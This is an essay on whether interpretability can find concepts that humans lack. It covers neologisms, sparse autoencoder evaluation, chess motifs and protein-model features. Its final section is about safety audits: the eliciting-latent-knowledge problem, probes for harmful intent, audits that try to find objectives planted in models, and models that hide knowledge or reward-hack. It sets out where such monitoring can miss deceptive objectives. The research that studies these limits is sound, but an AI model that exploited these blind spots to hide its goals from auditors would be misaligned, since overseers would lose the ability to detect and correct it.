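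The concept behind "lack" is brevity, which people already have, so none of this makes the word evidence of a machine-specific concept. Someone might even guess that a "lack answer" would have little in it, but people didn't know how models would respond to the word.

### Naming a concept is easier than discovering one

The researchers produced the training answers for the seven concepts with instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so they knew what each word should mean and could check the model's descriptions. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can name a human concept, not whether it can reveal one that humans lack.

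Two other experiments come closer to discovery. In the first, done for the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Answers requested as "extremely good" in this new sense had an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for those requested as "extremely not good". The gap is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. The concept came from Gemma's own ratings, but what the researchers learned about it was easy to put into words. Gemma tended to rate effusive answers highly and often gave refusals its lowest ratings.

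In the later paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to stand for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. People can measure this property but would struggle to recognise it by reading. The new word produced such answers 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Only 4% of answers were short when the prompt combined the word with a request for numbers, so the word didn't merely stand for short answers.

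A researcher could use this word regularly without knowing what makes Gemini assign an answer a high probability. The position paper acknowledges that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. It counts a word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it, which is a reasonable standard for controlling a model but a low one for understanding it.

### Do new words work better than old ones?

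Later experiments give some evidence on whether descriptions would be enough, at least for models. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained Mistral 7B on one new word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The words closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap, respectively, while the plain English instructions used to create the training data closed 94.8% and 85.7%. The new words therefore had no clear advantage for these concepts.

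When asked to explain the new word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes produced other made-up words, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new token, so they may not be names for machine concepts.

A description can also have too strong an effect. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a word for recasting, a teaching method in which the teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. They used only definitions, with no examples of lessons, and tested the word on a small language model acting as an English teacher:

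| What the prompt contained | Recast a sentence with a mistake | Corrected a sentence with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 62% | 54% |
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 70% |
| The word "recasting" and all the definitions | 94% | 90% |

With the definitions in the prompt, the model recast nearly everything but asked the required follow-up question only 63% of the time, compared with 98% with the new word. The new word was less effective but interfered less with the other instructions.

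A word can also help a model apply a skill more than its definition does. In *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026), models saw three examples of XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ, so that 101 and 011 give 110. Adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy more than adding a written definition. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in print, so the models had probably seen it in use far more often. Models may need similar practice with a new word before it helps them more than its definition.

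Hewitt and colleagues also hoped that new words would combine with one another and with ordinary language, but this doesn't happen automatically. When Park and colleagues used their two words together, the score for child-friendly answers fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, got better results by also training a new word for "and". They tested it on pairs of requests, such as a language and a word limit, at least one of which hadn't been used to train it. With the new "and", the model met both requests 76.9% of the time, compared with 71.8% for written instructions and 66.4% when the ordinary word "and" joined the learned tokens.

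### Finding a trait that people cannot see

The most encouraging follow-up studies subliminal learning, in which a model can pass on a trait through data that mean nothing to a human reader. For example, if a model is prompted to love cats and then to write lists of numbers, another copy of the model trained on those numbers can pick up the preference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the trait from the numbers. They trained a string of 128 embeddings to make the numbers more probable, asked the model to put that string into words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

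This is much closer to discovery, because nobody could have detected the cat trait by reading the numbers. But the trait came from an English prompt, so an English answer already existed. Without the search for the best sentences, the model often defaulted to "You are a helpful assistant".

The study also shows why a good score isn't enough. The average prediction error was 0.523 with an empty prompt and 0.410 with the original prompt about the animal. The recovered descriptions reached 0.437, closing 76% of the gap between the two. Another method produced gibberish that reached 0.452, closing 63% of the gap, but the gibberish never named the animal and barely affected the model's stated preference.

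Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill also trained a separate model to translate learned embeddings into English in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026). When used as prompts, the translations kept 32% of the original performance on average. The model learned from existing descriptions of tasks, so it is probably biased towards familiar phrases, like the models that label features.

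A new word might be more useful for generating examples of a concept than for defining it. Park and colleagues asked their model for child-friendly, "not" child-friendly and "anti-" child-friendly answers, and found that the answers became increasingly technical. A researcher with a word for an unknown concept could ask for more of it, less of it or its opposite, and try to learn the concept by comparing the results, much as the grandmasters learned from chess positions. If the concept were alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, she might never learn it, even though she could use the word to control the model.

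## How can an explanation be checked when no human holds the concept?

Researchers usually check an explanation against a concept they already have. If a feature is labeled as responding to beaks, anyone can sort photographs by whether they show a beak, then see whether the feature's activations match. Nobody can do this sorting for a machine-specific concept. A researcher may have a direction in the network, hundreds of inputs that activate it and even a new word for it, but she has no independently sorted examples to compare with the activations.

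A researcher who lacks the concept can still test what follows from an explanation of a feature, such as which new inputs should activate the feature or how the network's answers should change when she switches it off. A wrong explanation can pass any one of these tests, so she needs to know which mistakes each test would detect.

### Recognising a concept without naming it

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, which Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose presented at ICLR in 2026, drops the requirement for a label. It counts a feature as interpretable if a person can distinguish inputs that activate it from inputs that don't. The person doesn't have to name what the activating inputs share, just as a birdwatcher can tell two warblers apart without knowing how.

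Their main method is the intruder test, in which a judge reads four passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 105 features, people were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The human judges were the researchers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83, though the people generally did better.

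Paulo and Belrose welcome that last result because it suggests that the language model isn't using convoluted patterns that people can't see. But the result also shows that the test depends on a judge who can see the pattern, even though the judge doesn't have to name it. A concept that people can't pick up from four passages gets the same score as noise.

The second method, example embedding scoring, uses a much smaller model to turn each passage into a list of numbers. It then checks whether a new passage that activates the feature is closer to other activating passages than to the rest. The correlation between these scores and the human intruder scores rose from 0.42 to 0.78 after the researchers tuned the small model on about 300 features whose labels already scored well. The tuning therefore taught the model what counts as similar using features that were easy to name.

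A feature can also pass either test for a trivial reason. In the random network that Heap and colleagues studied, one feature responded to the letters "Stark". Most people would pick out the passage that lacked those letters, even though the network had learned nothing.

### Near misses in chess

An explanation is easier to check if it is exact enough for a computer to apply. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models explain why the chess program Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another. The models wrote each idea, or motif, as a short program that returns true or false for any position, so nobody has to judge whether a motif applies.

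Press and Golubev started from 100 positions in master games. For each one, Stockfish played on from its best move and from a weaker alternative. A good motif should be true after the best move and false after the alternative. They also created near misses, in which the player starts with the best move but soon makes a mistake and loses the advantage. The motif should be false for these positions too, even though they look a lot like the good ones.

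Press and Golubev showed a model four good chess positions and four bad ones. They then tested its motifs on eight new good positions, eight new bad ones and eight near misses, and took the lowest of the three accuracies as the score. Suppose the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly classifies all the good and bad positions but is wrongly true for every near miss. Its average accuracy would be 67%, but its score would be 0.

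When Press and Golubev simply asked eight language models for motifs, the models' average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. Many motifs described incidental details, such as White's queen being on d1 and Black's on a5. Their method, BinProp, has a model propose general motifs over 100 rounds. It keeps those that are true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, unless they overlap too much with a better motif. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp then selects the motifs that best fit a particular move. Every model scored higher with BinProp, between 17.4% and 29.6%. Anthropic's Fable 5 gained the most, rising from 3.1% to 29.6%.

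A meaningless rule, such as "the player has an odd number of legal moves", could get a higher near-miss score than a sensible one. A rule that answered at random would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of three such results, with eight positions in each group, would average about 35%. This is higher than all sixteen of the models' averages. Real motifs score lower because the positions in a group resemble one another, so a motif is often wrong about most of a group at once. BinProp would probably reject the meaningless rule, since it should hold about equally often in winning and losing positions.

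Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations, one from each method, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. On questions where the players were unanimous, they preferred BinProp's 74.6% of the time, with an even wider interval. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time.

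Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't test whether the engine reasons with these motifs. BinProp doesn't use the engine's internals, so a motif could be excellent chess advice and play no part in Stockfish's calculations. The study does show that people can check an unfamiliar rule once someone has written it down exactly. For example, one motif counts only the pieces in a block of squares in the middle of the board and requires a two-point lead there, which few players would think of doing but any player could apply.

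### Why examples can't settle the matter

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to show that evidence can support incompatible predictions equally well. Something is grue if it is green and people examine it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

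A feature could have the same kind of split meaning. If it responded to beaks in daylight and to wheels at night, it would look like a beak feature in a collection of daytime photographs. The number of ways to sort the photographs that fit the evidence doubles with each photograph the researcher hasn't tested. If there are only 30 possible photographs and she has seen how the feature responds to 20 of them, each of the other ten could activate it or not, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of sorting them fit everything she has seen.

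*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this point to the whole field, noting that explanations can fit the observed data equally well but make arbitrarily different predictions on new data. Near misses help because they test cases where a plausible rival explanation would lead to a different prediction, but someone still has to think of that rival.

W. V. Quine's example in *Word and Object* (1960) is harder to deal with. A linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Examining one more emerald at the right time would distinguish green from grue, but seeing another rabbit won't help the linguist, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages.

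A researcher who studies a machine-specific concept may be choosing between several human concepts that are all wrong, whereas Quine's linguist has the right translation among the candidates, if a right one exists.

### What interventions add

A researcher can do more with a network than the linguist can do with a speaker. She can construct inputs that don't occur in her data, and she can change a feature directly and see how that affects the network. If a later layer counts animals, for example, and the feature adds one to the count for each rabbit rather than one for each ear or leg, then "rabbit" describes the feature's role better than "rabbit part". Quine could fairly object that this assumes the layer counts animals, but she can test that assumption too.

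*InterPLM* (2024) studies ESM-2, a protein language model that learns to predict hidden amino acids in protein chains. Some of the model's features are active on the amino acid glycine wherever it occurs, while others are active on glycine in collagen-like regions, where it occurs at every third position. The label "glycine" fits every input that activates either kind. The researchers increased the activation of features of each kind at a single glycine. The general features affected the prediction only at that position, but the collagen-related ones also made glycine more likely three positions later. Intervening on the features thus revealed a difference that the label "glycine" does not capture.

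Interventions need a comparison, because deleting almost any part of a network has some effect. Liu and Deng deleted features that seemed to promote particular tokens. They paired each one with a control feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and changed the activation by the same amount, but didn't seem to promote a coherent set of tokens. Across 16 sets of tests, deleting the original feature affected the token it was predicted to promote more than deleting the control did in 88–100% of pairs.

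Even so, a successful intervention doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small networks for circuits (sets of parts that together perform a task) and found many different ones that passed its tests perfectly, each with several valid interpretations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A researcher could edit a network successfully using features that the autoencoder had barely learned.

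### Teaching another agent

Schut and colleagues extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero and kept only those whose examples helped a weaker network choose moves in new positions. This test doesn't require a human to understand the concept, and it rules out candidates that fit only the original examples.

Press and Golubev ran a similar test with a much simpler student. They gave it ten motifs, let it learn a weight for each, and had it choose between continuations of new games. Sets of motifs with higher near-miss scores produced students that agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66). This is better evidence for the motifs than the players' preferences are, because it doesn't depend on which explanation sounds more convincing.

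As with the grandmasters, though, a student might improve without learning the intended concept. In subliminal learning, an extreme case, a copy of a model can acquire a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and a researcher would be wrong to think the lists were teaching it arithmetic. Using students whose design and training differ from the original model's would make such accidents less likely.

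### Planted answers

Researchers can work around the lack of known correct answers by building artificial data from concepts they have chosen. They can then test whether a method recovers those concepts and whether a reconstruction score is a good guide to success.

Reconstruction accuracy appears to be a poor test of whether an explanation is true. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features planted in the data while explaining about 71% of its variance. This can happen if a few common features account for most of the variance, or if the autoencoder learns blends of features that together reconstruct the data well. As with natural language autoencoders, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description of what the activation contains.

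*SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures how closely each learned direction matches a planted feature, and how many different planted features the learned directions match. If four learned directions best match planted features 1, 1, 2 and 3, the uniqueness score is 3/4. Without the uniqueness score, an autoencoder could do well by finding the easiest feature many times.

But the people who plant the answers also decide what form a concept takes. If they plant single directions, an autoencoder designed to find directions has an advantage it may not have in a real network. The same autoencoder could recover every planted direction and still split a circular representation of the weekdays into separate features. A failure on planted data is therefore more informative than a success, because a method that can't find the kind of concept it was designed to find will probably not do better with other kinds.

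### Does the feature come back?

Many features don't reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the features from two such runs on Llama 3 8B. Only 30% had a close counterpart in the other run.

Yet many of the features that did not recur across runs were quite interpretable, so each run had probably missed some real patterns. Keeping only the recurring features would discard these patterns. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) pools the features from several runs before selecting the most stable ones, but this selection would still exclude concepts that rarely appear.

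Shorter lists of features are more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an autoencoder with only 15 features five times, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs. But a short list can be stable because its categories are broad, and broad categories may combine concepts that the network represents separately. A fault in the data would also recur in every run. If all the photographs of herons had the same watermark, every autoencoder could find a watermark feature.

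### Checking features against biology

An explanation of a protein model can be checked against biology, because proteins have structures and functions whether or not anyone has described them. *InterPLM* compared ESM-2's features with Swiss-Prot, a database where biologists record what the parts of proteins do. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a recorded concept, compared with at most 46 single units. When the researchers shuffled the network's weights, no features matched a biological concept, although hundreds still matched single amino acids.

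That control is encouraging because the usual label scores had barely distinguished trained language models from random ones. *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that predicts how proteins fold, also found a difference, with database entries providing labels for 13.7% of its features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained list.

The matching rule can make a name seem to fit a feature better than it does. One of ESM-2's features is active at only two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. The feature is never active outside the domain, so its precision is 1, but it covers only 1.1% of the domain, so its recall is 0.011. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02. *InterPLM* instead counts the domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it, which raises both recall and the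 F1 score to 1. This is a sensible way to find features that detect domains, but this feature may represent only those two positions.

Fewer than 20% of the features had a Swiss-Prot label, and some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. Feature 939 is active on one amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. Swiss-Prot recorded the pattern in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature, and a second database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, found at least 491 similar missing entries in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by shape.

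These corrections are useful, but they don't reveal machine-specific concepts, because biologists already knew the patterns and had failed to record some instances. A feature that matches no database entry may also represent a concept humans already have. *InterPLM* describes a feature that detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short functional patterns in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025.

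Silberg and colleagues also used a check that doesn't need a database entry. For 615 of 10,240 features, the regions that activated the feature had consistently similar shapes, even in proteins that nobody had annotated. This similarity is evidence that the feature groups proteins in a physically meaningful way, but it doesn't show that the feature represents the shape, because related proteins tend to share many other properties.

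Sometimes the only evidence about what a feature represents is which other features are active at the same time. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied two models of gene activity in single cells, in which 41–55% of features had no annotation. At least 95% of these unannotated features tended to be active together with annotated ones. The researchers conclude that most of them are probably not random noise, but do not conclude that they are biologically meaningful. A feature that tracked differences in how laboratories prepared the cells could also be active alongside real biological features.

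### When a feature meets new data

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, a model of DNA. One of the model's features is associated with prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. The feature is also active on spacers, short pieces of mostly viral DNA that bacteria store in stretches of their genome called CRISPR arrays, and it remained active when researchers scrambled the spacers' letters. It might represent viral origin in general, or it might respond to two separate things, prophages and any sequence in a spacer's position. This is an example of the problem Goodman described, in which the same evidence fits more than one concept.

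*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best specialised program. The name "prophage" is therefore roughly right, but testing only a few well-chosen genomes would have made it look much more accurate.

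Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed 305 regions that DNA models had flagged as viral but that were missing from the list of known prophages. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest had weak signs of viral DNA or were other kinds of mobile DNA. These mismatches with the list were sometimes discoveries, but much more often they were doubtful or mistaken.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* turned a finding about a network into a claim about patients. The network detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Nine features accounted for most of its success, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Earlier research had linked the disease to chemical marks on DNA, not to fragment length.

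The researchers then built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Its estimated chance of ranking a random patient above a random healthy person was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a classifier based on the chemical marks. The confidence intervals were very wide, 0.56 to 0.95 for length and 0.29 to 0.79 for the marks, so the evidence that length works better is weak. Goodfire also accepts that length might reflect how the samples were collected.

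This is still a good example of how to check an unfamiliar feature, because the prediction could have failed on people the network had never seen. Fragment length is an ordinary concept, and the possible discovery is its connection with the disease. The researchers could build the simple classifier only because the nine features correlated with something people could measure.

### What a checked proof establishes

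Mathematicians can check some AI results without sharing the AI's concepts. In 2026, AI systems proved several long-standing open problems, some with proofs written for Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean only checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which doesn't require understanding what the proof is about.

A valid proof establishes a theorem but gives little evidence of how anyone found it. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One person might discover this by picturing L-shaped strips that fit around a square, while another might notice the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16 and guess the rule. Both could submit the same proof, which shows that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², and Lean would accept it from either of them. An AI's proof likewise doesn't reveal which concepts the network used to find it. Mathematicians may learn a new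 definition from the proof, but only evidence from inside the network could show that the network used that concept.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

In a small enough network, a researcher can establish the first kind completely. A network that adds hours on a 12-hour clock has only 12 × 12 = 144 possible inputs, so she can try them all. But she still wouldn't know whether it adds angles with the trigonometric formulas or uses the "pizza" algorithm, because both give the right answers. To find out, she would have to look at the network's intermediate steps.

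### One feature, three explanations

Suppose a feature in a bird classifier has a value of 8 for some sparrows, some owls and one species of duck, and 0 for all other birds. Ornithologists have no reason to group these birds together. In every photograph that activates the feature, the bird has barred feathers and is near a mossy branch. A researcher considers three explanations:

- The birds share a fine plumage texture that nobody has noticed.
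- One camera took all of these photographs and left a faint pattern on them.
- The feature is a mixture of barred feathers and mossy branches, each of which adds 4 to its value.

She works out what each explanation predicts:

| Test | Unknown texture | Camera pattern | Bars and moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs from the same collection | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Same birds and branches, different camera | 8 | 0 | 8 |
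| Same birds and camera, plain background | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Mossy branch with no bird, different camera | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Network's answer when she sets the feature to 0 | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The first and last tests can't distinguish between the three explanations. Reconstruction can't either, since the feature's values are the same whatever she thinks they mean. The feature could reappear in every training run under any of the three, and a student network could learn any of them from the same photographs. People might do well on an intruder test just by looking for moss, even if the network ignored the moss. Planted data could show whether her autoencoder tends to produce mixtures, but not whether this feature is one.

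The three middle tests work because she chose photographs on which the explanations disagree. Suppose the results are 8, 8 and 0. The camera pattern fails the first of these tests, and the mixture fails the other two. The texture passes all three, but so would any other feature the birds share that she hasn't thought of, such as how they hold their heads.

She could next blur the feathers in the photographs without changing each bird's outline or posture. If the feature's value fell to 0, she would have reason to examine the feathers under a microscope. She might find that the spacing of the finest bars predicts the feature's value for birds the network has never seen. She could then describe the concept in a sentence and teach other people to measure it, so it would no longer be machine-specific, even if nobody could see the bars with the naked eye.

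## What can a safety audit miss if it looks for named concepts?

Companies audit AI systems before release to check whether they might deceive users, help with crimes or pursue unintended goals. An auditor who uses interpretability usually starts with a named concept, such as "deception" or "harmful intent", and searches the network's activations for it. If she finds nothing, the network may have no such state, or it may have a state that leads to the same harm but is organised in a way her search can't detect.

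### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, showed how this could happen even when the network has the information the auditor wants. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery, in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. A network called the predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The system carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to the owner.

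A video can look good because the diamond is safe or because a convincing fake is in front of the camera. The predictor can reliably forecast the second kind of video only if its calculations somehow take the fake into account. In that sense, it has information that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such information.

The owner could train a reporter, a second model that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A probe is a very simple reporter. She can train the reporter only on cases where she knows the answer, and at least two very different reporters would do well on those: a direct translator, which uses the activations to determine where the diamond is, and a human simulator, which predicts what the owner would believe after watching the video.

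| What happens | What the owner would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a clumsy fake | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters disagree only about the perfect fake, which the owner can't label correctly. Her mistakes would even favour the simulator. If she labels 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 990.

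### Why unfamiliar concepts make the reporters harder to tell apart

If the predictor had a single unit for "the diamond is in the vault", a direct translator would only have to read that unit. That would be much simpler than simulating a person, so a training penalty on complexity should favour the translator.

But the predictor might have no concept of a diamond's location. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that instead represents what is at each point in space, so the translator has to check every point to find the diamond. A predictor that represented only atoms would need an even longer translation. Suppose the human simulator takes 1 million numbers to specify. If a translation from familiar concepts took 10,000, the penalty would select the translator. But if the predictor's concepts were so foreign that the translation took 100 million, the penalty would select the simulator,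 which would still take 1 million because its size depends on how people think, not on how the predictor works.

Better training data helps only up to a point. The owner could ask someone to stage thefts and report what happened, since a person who planned a trick knows about it even if an observer doesn't. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a person who thinks of every trick humans know. People could try to adopt the predictor's model of the world and use it to label cases. But in the worst case, nothing in that model corresponds to a diamond, so they could use it to predict the video and still not know whether the diamond was safe.

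Christiano and colleagues reason about the worst case, so they reject a training method if they can describe any coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that correct answers to easy questions don't guarantee correct answers to hard ones, but not that real reporters usually become human simulators. They doubt that an AI system would reason purely in terms of fundamental physics, and worry more about messy mismatches in which people wouldn't recognise the network's concepts as concepts at all.

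### Do probes for harmful intent work on unfamiliar data?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different collections. Some of the test prompts were harmful requests disguised to look innocent. Others contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something innocent with the text, such as repeat it in capital letters. A probe that only detected alarming words would have done badly on these prompts.

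They compared an ordinary linear probe with probes that could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The results showed the opposite. The score was the chance that a random harmful prompt would rank above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single feature could fit even the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features fit them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

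Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on its reconstructions of the activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048, to about 0.95, on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from about 0.1% to about 5%. An auditor who tested only familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

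An auditor might have searched the features for "harmful intent", found no good match and concluded that the network couldn't recognise harmful requests. That conclusion would have been badly wrong. Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the features did poorly. The autoencoder may have failed to learn the concept, or the network may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe may combine many others. "Harmful intent" may also be too vague and dependent on the labellers' values to have a simple representation, though the linear probe's success makes that less likely.

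The features did help in an unplanned way. One feature, which responded to question marks, separated early versions of the two training sets very well because only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Nobody would have thought of training a probe for question marks, so this is an advantage of starting without a list of concepts. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could find such accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods than autoencoders.

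A score of 0.999 is excellent evidence that a probe for a named concept works on unfamiliar wording, but it doesn't solve the problem of the diamond. People could tell which of the unfamiliar prompts were harmful, so a probe for "a careful person would call this harmful" would have scored just as well as a probe for harm itself. The difference would matter only for a harmful plan that careful people couldn't recognise as harmful, and the test didn't include any.

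### Can auditors find an objective that researchers planted?

Researchers measure how often audits succeed by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking an auditor to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (2026) introduced 56 such models, which cover 14 behaviours between them. The auditor is an AI agent that questions the model over several turns, uses whatever tools the researchers allow and then names the behaviour.

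The agents succeeded most often with tools that helped them write prompts and study the answers, without looking at activations. This is disappointing for interpretability, but it partly reflects how much the models revealed in conversation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for a clinical setting and gave an agent 15 turns to find each one. Agents that could only ask questions did much better on models that often stated their bias (rank correlation 0.79). We expect such agents to struggle with a model that never mentions its bias, and examining the model's internals should be most useful in that case.

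But an auditor can have the right evidence and still miss the answer. *How to train your model organism* discusses a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool's output contains good clues but the agent does no better with the tool than without it. The study therefore measured the relevant information in each tool's output separately from the agent's success. After a failed audit, it is worth checking whether the tool's output lacked the clues or the agent overlooked them.

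Researchers choose what to plant in a model, as they do with artificial data, so they can usually describe it in a sentence. This was also true of the hidden motive in the model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited. The success rates measure how often auditors find behaviours that people can name, so they provide very little evidence about whether auditors would find an objective that arose during ordinary training and depends on a machine-specific concept.

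### How much does it mean to find nothing?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous objective, and an audit that never raises a false alarm finds 90% of planted objectives in tests. If all 100 real objectives resemble the planted ones, the audit misses 10 and passes 910 models, of which 10/910 ≈ 1.1% are dangerous.

Now suppose that half of the real objectives depend on unfamiliar concepts and the audit finds only 10% of those. It misses 5 of the familiar ones and 45 of the unfamiliar ones, so it passes 950 models, of which 50/950 ≈ 5.3% are dangerous. The audit still reduces the risk from the original 10%, but the remaining risk is nearly five times what the auditors would report, and they could not have discovered this from their tests with planted objectives.

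In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues warn that audits of this kind can create false confidence. If a search covers 30% of a network's computation, a mechanism for deception may be in the other 70%. They also describe a team that inspects the 1,000 features whose labels seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds no cause of deception. A feature with a harmless label could still contribute to deception. If the team searches a simplified copy of the network, such as one built from sparse features, a mechanism missing from the copy may still exist in the original.

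Barez and colleagues recommend reporting exactly what the search covered. For example, an auditor should report finding no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that none exists. These scores estimate how much each connection contributes to the output. This is good advice, but it only addresses the parts of a network that nobody examined. An auditor could examine every feature and still overlook the important one because its label seemed harmless. Barez and colleagues also recommend combining interpretability with tests of behaviour, which don't depend on labels.

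Tests of behaviour can also miss real problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied methods that are supposed to make a model forget hazardous information. The models did worse on questions about that information, but most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

### Are named concepts enough for now?

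There is a good case that named concepts are enough for much of today's safety work. People define the harms they worry about, such as fraud, sabotage and theft, in human terms. Language models learn human distinctions from their training text, probably including something close to the concept of a lie. The probe for harmful intent is one success. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports another, in which probes detect a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a high score instead of doing the task.

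An auditor also doesn't need to understand everything a network does. The owner of the diamond needs a truthful answer to only one question, whether the diamond is still there, and Christiano and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary question. If the answer is no, she can reject the plan without knowing how the thief fooled the camera.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards this more practical approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. His team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within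 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

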